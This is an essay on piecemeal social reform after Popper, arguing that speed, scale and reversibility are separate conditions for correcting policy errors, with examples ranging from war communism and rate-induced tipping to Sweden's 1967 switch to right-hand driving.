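# Speed, Scale and Reversibility as Conditions for Correcting Errors Step by Step

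## What piecemeal reform is and what it presupposes

Piecemeal reform, also known as incrementalism, is the practice of changing institutions in steps, comparing the results with what the reformers expected, and correcting mistakes. Its best-known defence is the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper called the practice piecemeal social engineering and contrasted it with utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a plan. Two cases from the last century suggest that a change can be slow, small or reversible without being all three, although people who favour piecemeal reform tend to describe it as if these properties came together.

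Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolshevik government in Russia nationalised industry, seized grain from the peasants and tried to do without private trade, a policy that became known as war communism. After the economy broke down, Lenin introduced the New Economic Policy, which in Popper's summary brought back money, markets, unequal incomes, private property and for a time even private enterprise in production. The same people who had made a very large and very fast change reversed most of it within a few years. They could not bring back the dead, and repairing a policy's effects is a separate task from reversing the policy.

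American health care took shape over decades without a master plan. In the history that Econlib's *fine tuning policy* summarises, the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav describe a long series of repairs, in which policies meant to fix a perceived problem had problems of their own, and further policies followed to fix those. They conclude that more patching will not help and that the country has to start the system afresh. Congress could in principle repeal all of these policies, but on Finkelstein and Einav's account, the country cannot get out of the present arrangement through more limited steps like those that produced it.

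If a fast change can be easier to reverse than a slow one, which of the three properties does error correction need?

### The correction loop

Correcting a policy mistake takes five stages: making a change, detecting an error, finding its cause, choosing a remedy and carrying it out. Together they form the correction loop.

Suppose a town council doubles the price of parking in the centre, hoping that commuters will leave their cars at home and shoppers will find a space. A sensible council writes down beforehand what it expects, such as one space in six free at midday and shop takings no lower than last year's. Otherwise it has nothing to compare the results with.

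Takings fall in March, but shopkeepers do not pool their figures, so the council hears of the trouble only in June, when the traders' association complains. Detection has taken three months, and would have taken longer in a town where traders were afraid to complain.

The traders blame the higher parking charge for their fall in takings, but that same spring a supermarket opened on the ring road and the water company dug up the main street. Working out which change caused which effect is called attribution, and here it requires a comparison. The council looks at a shopping street where the parking price did not change and finds that takings there fell about half as much, so the charge probably accounts for the other half of the fall. This takes the council until September. If it had also moved the bus stops in the week it raised the price, it might still be arguing about which change was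 responsible.

When the council votes in November, the officials who designed the charge defend it, and the treasurer has already promised the extra income to a youth club. This is entrenchment, the growth of dependence and vested interests that makes a change harder to undo over time. The council still votes against the charge, a contractor resets the machines, and the old price returns on 1 January. The correction time, from the start of the error until the remedy takes effect, is ten months, and a café that closed in August does not reopen.

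Popper described much the same procedure in *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book on method in the social sciences. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Popper's reformer goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", and avoids reforms so complex that he can no longer disentangle causes and effects.

Taking small steps does not guarantee that anybody learns from them. The loop also presupposes that signals arrive and are roughly right, and that somebody understands them and has a reason to act. The Econlib essayist doubts that these conditions often hold in politics, and borrows the writer David Epstein's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where the rules are stable and feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where the rules shift and feedback is late, misleading or absent. Car design is kind, which is how Porsche could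 refine one model for fifty years, whereas a national health system is wicked. That seems right as far as it goes, but the essayist applies the point to wholesale redesign as much as to small changes, and a reformer who cannot tell what one change did will hardly do better with fifty.

The same essay notes that attribution is sometimes unnecessary in a market. A seller can respond to a fall in price without knowing why it fell. Governments can do something similar when a change is easy to reverse. For example, the council could have restored the old price in June and watched what happened.

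### Popper's case against the grand plan

Popper's utopian engineer reasons that rational action needs an aim, so he settles the ultimate aim and draws a blueprint of the ideal society before he considers the means. The piecemeal engineer may or may not have such an ideal in mind. He looks for the worst and most urgent evils and fights those, partly because it is far easier for people to agree that somebody is suffering than to agree on what a perfect society would be.

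The piecemeal engineer's blueprints cover single institutions. Popper's examples are health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets to counter a depression, and educational reform. If such a blueprint fails, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult." Popper thinks the lower risk also makes the reform less controversial, so opponents can reach a compromise by democratic methods and nobody has to force the programme through.

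Much of the rest of Popper's chapter describes how a grand plan breaks the correction loop, though he does not use that term. Detection fails because rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, and the planners have to ignore complaints to get anywhere. They silence reasonable complaints along with unreasonable ones, so even a benevolent dictator cannot find out whether his measures work. Attribution suffers because too much changes together. Popper holds that reformers learn most from "the alteration of one social institution at a time", since only then can they see how it fits with the others. Deciding on a remedy becomes harder because people have made sacrifices for the blueprint and powerful interests have tied themselves to its success. Popper hopes for politicians who look for their own mistakes, but a grand plan gives them strong reasons to explain mistakes away.

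Popper answers two objections to piecemeal reform. The first is that social experiments have to be large, because we would learn nothing about socialism in a country by trying it in one village. Popper grants the point about the village, but replies that a new tax, a new kind of life insurance or a penal reform is also an experiment, and it takes place under realistic conditions in a working society. The second objection is that mechanical engineers plan whole factories on paper. Popper replies that they can do this because they have already made the mistakes. Somebody first built a model and improved it bit by bit, and the plan for the factory incorporates what engineers learned from earlier ones.

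For Popper, a reform is "small" if it alters one institution and leaves the rest of society in place, however large an area it covers. He says that such experiments still have repercussions throughout society. Unemployment insurance, for example, is a single institution on which millions of people may depend.

### Governments that the ruled can dismiss

Popper applies the same reasoning to rulers. He thinks we should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule, as political philosophers since Plato had asked. He sorts governments into two types: those "of which we can get rid without bloodshed", for example by general elections, and those that the ruled can remove only through a successful revolution, and so in most cases cannot remove at all. He calls the first type democracy and the second tyranny, and adds that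 his argument does not depend on these labels.

This definition does not assume that majorities are wise. Popper admits that a democracy may well adopt worse policies than a benevolent tyrant would. He still prefers a bad policy in a democracy where people can work for peaceful change to submission under even a wise tyranny, because he values being able to reverse the choice of ruler.

Voters also need to be able to tell who is responsible for errors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper preferred two-party systems to proportional representation because voters cannot easily tell which party in a coalition to blame. The entry fairly objects that in the United States, Popper's own example, one party often holds the presidency while the other controls part of Congress, which makes it just as hard for voters to assign blame.

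Dismissing a government does not undo what it did, but it removes the people with the strongest motive for defending the mistake, which helps when someone must decide on a remedy. A majority may, however, vote away this safeguard by abolishing the institutions that let it change its mind, and Popper can reply only that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof. Such a vote might alter only one institution, so it would count as a modest reform if reforms were judged by the number of institutions they change.

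### Several conditions in one

Popper's chapter contains at least four conditions for piecemeal reform. A failed reform should do little damage, readjustment should be easy, reformers should be able to trace effects to their causes, and they should alter one institution at a time. He treats these conditions as a single set, and they often do occur together.

The scale of a reform does not determine whether it can be reversed. When a county fells an ancient wood for a bypass, it makes one decision about one place, and everybody knows what caused the loss, but no readjustment will bring the wood back within several lifetimes. A government that puts the clocks forward in spring changes the daily routine of an entire country in one night, and it reverses the change in autumn.

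Popper says little about pace, and when he mentions time he mostly complains that utopians need too much of it. Their plan will outlast the people who drew it up, and the successors may want something else. Their method also becomes an excuse for putting off action until conditions improve, whereas a piecemeal reformer can start at any moment. He comes closest to recommending slowness when he advises reforming institutions "little by little, until we have more experience".

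Some readers nevertheless think Popper recommends slow reform. In *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, the philosopher Oseni Taiwo Afisi (2020) takes him to mean that we must attempt reform "slowly and piecemeal". Afisi also reports a reading by the Turkish philosopher Gürol Irzik, who reduces the method to two maxims, to change as few variables as possible and to make quantitatively small changes. Neither maxim sets a rate of change, but Irzik rejects both, partly because reformers who alter one thing at a time cannot get very much done within a reasonable period, and a country like Turkey has many urgent problems at once.

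Afisi, writing from Nigeria, shares the worry and proposes reforming "many pieces at once", then using regression analysis, a statistical technique, to estimate how much each reform contributed to the outcome. This would work in some cases, but only if the reforms vary separately, so that some towns get the new tax without the new school and others the school without the tax. If every place receives the whole package on the same day, statistics cannot separate the effects. Afisi also observes that society will change at a significant pace whether or not the reformer directs the change. This seems to me harder to get around, or at least Popper has no ready answer to it, because it means that reformers could never run a controlled experiment in which one institution changes and everything else stays the same.

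Slowness may still follow from the other conditions. If reformers change one institution at a time and wait for each result before starting on the next, the programme can go no faster than the results come in. But the pace then depends on how long correction takes, so where effects show within weeks, the steps can follow quickly. The political scientist Charles Lindblom later argued that a fast sequence of small steps can transform a society sooner than rare large ones.

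### How far a piecemeal reform may go

Piecemeal reform is less strictly limited to small changes than its name suggests. In *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, the political theorist Wout Cornelissen (2014) notes Popper's concession in *The Poverty of Historicism* that "we have put no limits to the scope of a piecemeal approach". For Popper, even a new constitution can count as piecemeal reform. Cornelissen also points out that Popper's warnings against large reforms in *The Open Society* are qualified by time. Popper says that the knowledge needed for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present", and that a complete reconstruction would not lead "at once" to a workable system. These qualifications allow that reformers might one day know enough to rebuild rationally on a large scale.

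Cornelissen therefore objects that if enough experience would justify a wholesale reform, no principle separates piecemeal from utopian reform. We would then learn which programmes were acceptable from whether the experiment succeeded, not from its planned scale.

Popper anticipated this difficulty and distinguished the piecemeal engineer from the holist by attitude. The piecemeal engineer, in the words Cornelissen quotes, approaches his problem "with an open mind as to the scope of the reform". The holist, Popper's name for someone who wants to remake society as a whole, has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. Popper supports the open-minded attitude by also claiming that nobody can gather in one place all the knowledge a total plan would require, and that nobody can stand outside the society he wants to rebuild.

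This answer meets part of the objection. A reformer who starts with one hospital and extends the scheme as results come in differs from one who has already decided on every hospital, even if both end up with the same system. But the distinction depends on the reformer's attitude, and two governments with opposite attitudes can pass an identical law. Popper's own classifications show how hard the test is to apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that while writing these books he classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, although rapid industrialisation and collective farming look to a present-day reader like clear examples of utopian engineering. The entry attributes this partly to his hopes for the revolution at the time.

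Willingness to change course also helps a reformer little when no other course is left. If a mistake has already reached everyone, or nobody can reverse it, an open-minded reformer is as stuck with it as a dogmatic one. So we have to consider the properties of the change itself as well as the attitude Popper appeals to, and those properties need separate names.

### Speed, scale and reversibility

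Speed is how much changes per unit of time. To judge whether a mistake can be caught, we need to compare speed with the time it takes to correct errors. A reform that spreads across a country in a year is fast if errors take three years to correct, but slow if they take a week.

Scale covers both step size, which is how far one change departs from the existing arrangement, and reach, which is how many people, places or systems the change affects before anyone can correct it. Changing the clocks, for example, is a small step with enormous reach. Containment is a limit on reach that holds even when the change goes wrong.

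A decision is reversible to the degree that people can withdraw it and return those it affected to a state acceptably close to their earlier one. This depends on the cost, the time allowed, and whether someone is able to act. The town council had the power to restore the old parking price but took ten months to do so, and by then the café was gone.

In a rapid AI transition, when AI changes the economy and institutions much faster than earlier technologies did, reformers may not be able to choose a slow pace. If correcting errors requires a slow pace, they would then lose the ability to do it. But if it requires reforms to be reversible and limited in reach, they may still be able to design reforms that way.

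## Speed, measured against the time a correction takes

The Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke made the classic argument for slow reform in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He wanted reform to proceed slowly but steadily, so that people could watch the effect of each step and let its success or failure guide the next. He admitted that reform might take many years this way, and he thought it should take that long.

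Burke also worried about what comes to depend on an old institution. After the revolutionaries in Paris confiscated the monasteries' property, he argued that abolishing a monastery after centuries is a different question from founding one, because things more valuable than the monastery itself have grown up around it, and nobody can destroy it without damaging them. This argument concerns the size of the step more than its speed. If France had closed its monasteries over thirty years, their tenants and pupils would have suffered the same loss in the end, unless they used that time to find other support.

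In his essay "On Being Conservative," excerpted in pulledquotes' *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott treats conservatism as a disposition rather than a doctrine. A person with this disposition, in the close paraphrase of Patheos' *What is Conservatism?*, prefers a slow pace to a rapid one and stops to observe the consequences and make adjustments. Such a person pauses partly because any innovation mixes gains and losses in a way that makes the balance hard to forecast. But he also minds losing familiar things, so he would want to go slowly even if he could foresee everything. Someone without that attachment still needs to pause, but only until the consequences show.

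In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that the Crown did something valuable in Tudor and early Stuart England by slowing enclosure, even though it could not stop it. Landlords were fencing off open fields and commons and turning cropland into sheep pasture. Later historians dismissed the Crown's resistance as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Governments often cannot choose the direction of a change, but they may be able to choose its rate, which determines whether people can find new livelihoods as fast as they lose their old ones. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Polanyi rejects the argument that enclosure was worthwhile in the long run because it supplied the wool industry, since that argument presupposes a market system England did not yet have.

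Suppose the towns around one district can take in 60 families a year. If landlords evict 50 families a year for four years, every family finds a place. If they evict all 200 in the first year, 140 families have nowhere to go that winter, and 80 still have nowhere the next. The total evicted is the same in both cases, but some of those 140 families will not survive until a place comes free.

### Too many trials at once

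The political scientist Edward Woodhouse applied the argument to modern technology in 2016, calling rapid pace the enemy of intelligent trial-and-error learning. His premise is that no person, organisation or society is clever enough to get complex new decisions right by analysis.

Woodhouse lists what learning by trial and error requires. Problems need time to show up; asbestos workers, for example, developed lung cancer only after some 20 years. Somebody needs the money, access and expertise to collect and interpret data, and the findings have to reach the people affected in time and in a form they can understand. Those people need somewhere to negotiate with the people in charge before the technology has gathered so much momentum that changing it seems hopeless. The people in charge also need a reason to negotiate.

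The more trials a society runs at once, the less attention each one gets. Chemical manufacturers have proposed several thousand new substances a year to the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose tiny testing staff could spend only weeks or months on each one instead of several person-years. Overwhelmed officials decided to ignore a provision of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 that required a new study every time a manufacturer put an approved chemical to a new use. According to Woodhouse, most of the 80,000 chemicals in commerce have never been adequately tested.

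His other main example is nuclear power. Manufacturers designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors without waiting for operating experience with smaller ones. The industry then spread to many countries before it knew what to do with the waste or whether the public would accept the technology.

More staff would have helped with the chemicals. An office with 100 reviewers and 2,000 notifications a year has about two and a half weeks of one reviewer's time for each notification. That time doubles if the office hires another 100 reviewers or if manufacturers send half as many notifications. Hiring would have helped much less with the reactors. Engineers can collect ten years of operating data in one year by running ten small reactors side by side, but they cannot find out in one year what happens to a reactor when it is ten years old.

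Woodhouse agrees that a sensible society would spend more on monitoring, but he thinks enough haste makes effective monitoring impossible, so he would also cut the number of trials. As a thought experiment, he suggests letting firms deduct the cost of an innovation from their taxes only if somebody had certified it as a high social priority. This might halve the number of innovations, and he admits the idea is outlandish by present standards. Yet he ultimately asks for a pace that matches a society's capacity to monitor, so like Polanyi he is comparing two rates, either of which could change.

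Rapid change can lengthen the time a correction takes as well as spread the error. If notifications arrive faster than the office can handle them, the queue grows every month, and an error in the newest chemical takes longer to discover than an error in last year's.

### Small steps in quick succession

Lindblom, on whose early work Woodhouse builds, worried much less about pace. In a 1979 article, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", he treated the speed of change as a product:

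speed = step size × frequency of steps

Davis's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* summarises Lindblom's conclusion that small steps are ordinarily the fastest way to bring about a large change, because they do not cause political upheaval and so governments can take them often.

A government that raises the state pension age by three months every year, for example, raises it by five years in two decades. A government that raises it by five years at once, but can get such a reform through parliament only once every 25 years, moves more slowly on average. It also gets only one chance to see how employers and older workers respond, rather than twenty.

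The equation is true by definition, but whether small steps come often enough depends on politics. They may not if one step uses up the goodwill needed for the next, or if the parts of a reform work only together, as advocates of shock therapy said of the post-communist economies. Davis adds that people who practise incrementalism may come to think timidly, and that the pace can be frustratingly slow. So Lindblom's argument shows that step-by-step reform can be fast, which distinguishes it from Burke's version, but not that such reform usually is fast.

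For reformers who wait for the results of each step, Lindblom's equation also limits speed to the step size divided by the correction time. Suppose it takes six months to learn how a three-month rise in the pension age has worked and to correct any problems. The government can then raise the age by six months a year. If this takes three years, it can raise the age by only one month a year. Burke's slow progress is the right policy when correction takes three years, but it is needlessly slow when correction takes six months.

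### How far an error spreads before somebody corrects it

Waiting between steps does not help with a change that keeps spreading by itself while nobody knows that it is faulty. Suppose builders adopt a new kind of wall insulation that traps damp, and 500 houses already have it. The number of houses doubles every *d* months, and it takes *L* months to notice the damp, trace it to the insulation and stop the installations. By then the number of affected houses has grown by a factor of

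2^(*L*/*d*)

The exponent is simply the number of times that exposure doubles before the correction takes effect. With a constant doubling time, three cases look like this:

| Doubling time (*d*) | Correction time (*L*) | Growth in exposure | Houses affected | House-months of damp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 2 times | 1,000 | about 8,700 |
| 2 months | 12 months | 64 times | 32,000 | about 91,000 |
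| 2 months | 2 months | 2 times | 1,000 | about 1,400 |

If the insulation spreads six times as fast and the inspectors work at their old speed, 32,000 houses are damp instead of 1,000. If the inspectors put moisture sensors in a sample of walls and stop the installations after two months, this faster correction brings the number back to 1,000, even though the insulation still spreads six times as fast.

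Correcting an error quickly also helps more when change is fast. Correcting it two months sooner halves the number of damp houses if exposure doubles every two months, but reduces the number by only about 11 per cent if exposure doubles every year.

The last column shows the total time that houses spend damp, which is much lower for the fast change with fast correction than for the slow change with slow correction. But a building industry that adopts new products six times as fast will probably also adopt more bad ones. If it makes six times as many mistakes a year and each lasts a sixth as long, the house-months of damp per year are the same.

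Sales of real products do not keep doubling. They level off when most houses have insulation, and some changes spread at a steady rate because a fixed number of crews can treat only so many houses a month. At a steady rate, halving the correction time halves the number of additional houses, which is useful but makes much less difference than it would if the number were doubling. The formula also leaves out how many people the change affected at the start. If that number is ten million, a single doubling adds another ten million, so a cap on exposure can matter more than the ratio.

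### Harm that takes decades to appear

Sensors work on damp because it is present in the walls from the first winter, but asbestos gave no comparable sign. The correction time for such a hazard is the latency period (the years before illness appears) plus the years people then take to recognise the cause and act.

Suppose that use of a similar material doubles every two years, the illness appears after 20 years, and the authorities need two more years to ban the material. Exposure doubles eleven times in those 22 years, which multiplies it by 2,048. Even if the authorities banned the material on the day the first illness appeared, exposure would still have multiplied by 1,024. To hold it to a single doubling over the 22 years, they would have to slow the growth in use long before they had any evidence against the material.

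The advocates of slowness have a point here, because better institutions cannot fully solve the problem of harms that take decades to appear. Animal experiments or early changes in the lungs can sometimes reveal the harm sooner, but only if somebody already suspects what kind of harm to look for. Woodhouse cites the long testing period for new medicines as a delay that most people have come to accept, despite complaints from patients, doctors and economists. Even that delay is far shorter than 20 years, so a trial of a few years would catch many dangerous drugs but miss one whose harms appeared as slowly as those of asbestos.

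Social reforms can have latent effects too. If a ministry changes how schools teach reading, it will need about 20 years to learn how the change affected adult earnings. But it can test the children's reading after a few months, and a method that leaves them unable to read is unlikely to raise their earnings later. The case for going slowly is therefore strongest where harm is latent and nobody has a reliable early measure of it.

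A ban also doesn't help people who have already breathed in the fibres. Cancers keep appearing among them for decades afterwards, however quickly the material spread, though slower use would have led to fewer cases.

### When the pace itself does the damage

In all these examples the change contained a mistake, such as faulty insulation, and speed spread it further. But some systems can fail under a fast change even when every stage of it would be harmless if it came slowly enough. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) named this failure rate-dependent tipping in *Tipping points in open systems*, and other authors call it rate-induced tipping. The paper distinguishes it from tipping caused by conditions crossing a critical level and from tipping caused by random disturbances that knock a system out of its usual state.

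Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, compare a system to a ball resting in a well that moves when outside conditions change. A marble in a shallow dish behaves the same way. If someone slides the dish slowly along a table, the marble stays near the bottom. If they jerk it the same distance, the rim passes under the marble before it starts to roll, and the marble ends up on the table. The dish's shape and final position are the same both times, so the different result comes from the speed. Moving the dish slowly after the marble has fallen out will not put it back.

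Ashwin and colleagues turn this into a condition for the simplest case. The system has a resting point, which drifts at a steady speed *r* as conditions change. The system is always moving towards the resting point, but it trails behind because it needs time to respond. If its recovery time is *T*, it settles at a distance of

lag = *r* × *T*

behind the resting point. The system can stray only a certain distance, the tipping radius *R*, before nothing pulls it back. It therefore keeps up as long as *r* × *T* is smaller than *R*, and tips if the product is larger.

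For example, if the resting point moves 2 units a month and the system takes 3 months to recover, the lag is 6 units. If the tipping radius is 5, the system tips. Halving the speed would prevent this by reducing the lag to 3 units, and so would shortening the recovery time to 2 months, which would reduce the lag to 4. As with the insulation, people can slow the change or speed up the response, but here they have to do it before the system tips, because correction afterwards may not bring it back.

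A slightly more realistic model shows why nobody would find the danger by examining the system at rest. Let *x* be the state of the system and *λ* a condition that rises at the speed *r*. The state changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*

where *μ* is a positive constant. Hold *λ* still at any value and the system has a stable resting point, so no level of *λ* is dangerous. To see what happens when *λ* moves, write *y* for *x* + *λ*. Then

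d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *μ* + *r*

If *r* is smaller than *μ*, the right-hand side is zero at *y* = −√(*μ* − *r*), and the system can settle there, at a constant distance behind its moving resting point. If *r* is larger than *μ*, the right-hand side is positive for every *y*, so *y* grows without limit.

Ashwin and colleagues also found this effect in a simple model of the Earth's energy balance. They changed the numbers that govern how much sunlight the planet reflects, keeping the starting and final values the same but varying the rate of change. At a rate of 0.18 a year, the temperature was disturbed for a while and then returned to its equilibrium, but at 0.19 it never returned. A planner who had raised the rate from 0.10 to 0.18 and seen the climate recover every time would have had little reason to fear the next small increase.

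Britain's electricity grid came close to a failure of this kind in 1990, when England's footballers played in a World Cup semi-final. The grid's operators had prepared for high demand at the end of the match but had not expected extra time and penalties. When the match finally finished, demand rose so rapidly that they had too little time to react, and the country narrowly avoided a blackout. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues argue that the problem was the rate of the increase rather than its peak. In their model of a power network, a rapid rise in demand could cause a permanent blackout at a level the network could have met if demand had risen more slowly. Some failures in the model were temporary, with a drop in voltage followed by a long recovery.

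Polanyi's evicted families loosely fit the same pattern. When a few villagers at a time lose their land, they can move into other work, but when a whole county is left destitute, its people may lose the health, skills and family ties they would need to start again. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that their classification may apply to economics and the social sciences. But nobody has measured the tipping radius of a society, so the theory gives reformers a reason to compare the pace of change with the pace of adjustment, but they can't use it to calculate a maximum safe speed.

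A moderate slowdown is not guaranteed to help either. According to *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023), even a slow change can make a complex ecological network collapse, and sometimes the only way to prevent this is to reduce the rate of change almost to zero. If human institutions behaved the same way, going slowly would offer little protection, and reformers would have to choose between changing the conditions and leaving them alone.

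### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A fast correction can also save a system that has already crossed a threshold. In climate science, a threshold is a level of warming beyond which some part of the climate, such as an ice sheet, can no longer keep its present state in the long run. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) showed that a brief crossing may do no lasting damage, because the system takes time to leave its old state.

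One test used a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, with a threshold set at 4°C of warming. In one run, warming peaked about 1°C above the threshold and took roughly 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The circulation fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres of water a second and stayed weak even after the planet had cooled. In another run, warming peaked about 2°C above the threshold, and the circulation weakened sharply. It then recovered because the warming was reversed sooner, settling at 1.5°C within 1,150 years.

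The mathematics goes back to Ritchie (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. Let *h* be the height of the overshoot as a fraction of the distance between the threshold and the safe level to which conditions return. Let *t* be the time spent above the threshold and *T* the system's own recovery time. For small, slow overshoots that rise and fall symmetrically, the system returns to its old state if

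*h* < 16 × (*T*/*t*)²

A system with a recovery time of 10 years that spends 40 years above its threshold can withstand an overshoot as large as the gap between the threshold and the safe level below it. If it spends 80 years there, the limit falls to a quarter of that, so doubling the time above the threshold is as dangerous as quadrupling the overshoot.

The time available for a reversal depends on the system. In the models that Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues used, ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation could stay above their thresholds for centuries, but the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest could do so for only decades or even a few years. A correction that takes thirty years might therefore be soon enough to save an ice sheet but far too late for the Amazon.

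This counts against slowness as a general rule. If a government requires long consultation before every change, it will make fewer hasty mistakes, but it will also take longer to reverse those it does make. A procedure that delays new measures but lets officials withdraw failed ones quickly would avoid this problem, provided rapid withdrawal is safe.

Reversing a change quickly is not always safe. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues describe "return tipping", in which somebody reverses conditions before they cross a threshold, but the speed of the reversal tips the system anyway because its resting point moves back faster than the system can follow. In some of their models, an intermediate rate of reversal was dangerous, while a slower one let the system keep up and a much faster change and reversal was over before the system had reacted. Similarly, a government that abolishes a mistaken subsidy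 overnight may ruin farmers who have adapted to it, even though they managed without it ten years earlier.

The overshoot results come from very simple models, most of them with a single timescale, and they assume that people know the threshold and can reverse course. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues note that available technology may not be able to cool the planet as fast as some of their scenarios require. Their co-author Peter Cox told Mongabay, in *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), that trying to slow and reverse climate change is always worthwhile. Another scientist, Lade, worried that readers would take the paper as permission to do nothing for a century. Such readers would be counting on a quick reversal while putting off building the means to achieve it.

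Those calculations also treat each system separately, although a failing ice sheet can disturb an ocean current. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) studied pairs in which a slow system acts on a fast one. As they strengthened the connection in their examples, the fast system at first stayed below its threshold, then crossed it and came back, and finally crossed it for good. The slow system tipped in the same way each time, so only the strength of the connection determined whether the fast one tipped too.

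## Scale, from the size of a step to the reach of its effects

The harm a mistake does depends on how far its effects spread as well as how fast. Scale covers both the size of a step and its reach, and the two often differ. A village school that abolishes timetables, marks and year groups takes an enormous step, but it affects eighty children. When a ministry moves the final school exam back by a week, the step is tiny but affects every family with a seventeen-year-old.

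Some changes also have a minimum size. A change is indivisible if carrying out part of it brings none of the benefit, or does harm. Half a bridge carries no traffic, and getting astronauts halfway to the Moon brings none of the benefit of a landing. In these cases the step is indivisible, although a failure may hurt few people. In other cases the reach is indivisible, because everyone in a connected system has to change together. Okinawa could drive on the right until 1978, while the rest of Japan drove on the left, only because no road joins them.

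### Sweden changes sides

On 3 September 1967 Sweden, with 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. It could not make the change gradually, a few streets or one type of vehicle at a time. According to the American highway official David Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, parliament had received the first bill on the subject at least forty years earlier. In 1955, 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided to switch anyway in 1963, mainly because Sweden's neighbours drove on the right and cross-border traffic was growing quickly.

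Delay made the switch more expensive. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and more than 600 million by the time it happened. Some of the increase was inflation, but much of it came from new buses and junctions that had to be converted too.

The switch took place in a moment, after four years of preparation. Swedish buses had their doors on the left, so operators rebuilt or replaced most of the fleet. About 1,650 of the 7,700 buses in service on the day had doors on both sides. Road crews put up duplicate signs on the right and covered those that would have misled people. They painted the new road markings in white, leaving the heads off some arrows until the last night, and the authorities told drivers to obey the old yellow markings until the switch.

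The planners could not test the switch itself, but they tested parts of it. In a simulator, drivers who practised on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than drivers who had never practised, so the planners advised against training people beforehand. They also photographed pedestrians and found that 70 per cent looked right before stepping off the kerb and only 15 per cent looked left, where the nearest cars would come from after the switch.

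Traffic stopped for five hours that Sunday morning in most of the country, and for 28 hours in Stockholm. Speed limits dropped, from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour in towns, and nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to remind people which way to look.

In the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual number for the season and total accidents were about average, although more cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first weeks. The average driver strayed back to the left at least once. Some experts had expected accidents to jump at once and then decline, and others had expected a moderate start followed by a rise, but neither happened in those two months.

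These figures do not show that driving on the right is safer. Lower speeds, the volunteers and nervousness could all have reduced deaths, and no Swedish road stayed on the left for comparison. Stockholm made the effect of the switch harder to isolate by adding one-way streets, banning daytime parking and scrapping tram lines at the same time, although it could have delayed at least the parking ban. Baldwin doubted that anyone could isolate the effect there.

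If switching to the other side of the road had been a mistake, it would have affected everybody on the first morning. The planners could control how much harm each driver's error did, because a driver who forgets which side to use is more likely to survive at 40 kilometres an hour than at a higher speed. They could also adjust the details afterwards, and by the end of October the government had raised several speed limits again.

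### Why small changes are easier to correct

Small changes hurt fewer people, but a better reason to favour them is that harm often grows faster than the shock that causes it. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the example of a fall from ten metres, which injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. They argue that anything fragile that has lasted must respond this way. A coffee cup that suffered a little lasting damage from every faint earth tremor, for example, would have broken long ago. So a hospital that loses 1 per cent of its budget in each of ten years may end up better off than one that loses 10 per cent at once, provided it recovers between cuts.

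Small changes also help people tell what caused a result. A small step changes fewer things at once, and a change with a small reach leaves other places unchanged to compare with, like the shopping street where parking still cost the same.

Limited reach also lets a society run several trials at once. Suppose one in five ideas for reducing truancy works, and each takes three years to judge. A ministry that tries the ideas one after another across the whole country will wait 15 years on average for a success. If it tries five ideas at once in five districts, it has a two-in-three chance of finding at least one success within three years, and each failure affects only one district.

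A smaller trial does less harm but also teaches less, because it is more likely to miss rare harms. If a new medicine harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such case. To have a 95 per cent chance, the researchers need about 30,000 patients.

### What local and short trials miss

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, compares piecemeal reform to climbing a hill by always going upwards. A climber who does this in fog will reach a top, but it may be a low one. Elster thinks many valuable reforms would never start if reformers relied on this method. Reformers hope to begin with part of a package, a few institutions or a short period, but he argues that each of these can mislead them.

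The parts of a package may depend on one another. Suppose a government believes that an economy would be more efficient without trade unions, employers' associations or other organised groups, and tries the idea in one sector first. Elster cites the economic theory of the second best, according to which removing one of several obstacles between an economy and its best state may improve matters, worsen them or make no difference. In a mining town with one employer and one union, for example, abolishing only the union leaves the employer free to push wages down. The trial would fail without showing whether the whole package works.

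Elster's example of starting with a few institutions is a reform that turns ordinary companies into firms that their workers own and run. The first such firms may do well because people try harder when they know they are part of an experiment, or because unusually skilled and committed workers join them. They may also attract cranks, and banks may refuse them credit, while political sympathisers may rescue them in a crisis. If worker-owned firms are good at copying and bad at inventing, a few of them can survive by copying other companies' inventions, which they could not do if every company were worker-owned. Some of these distortions make the reform look better than it is and others make it look worse, so evaluators cannot simply subtract them from the results.

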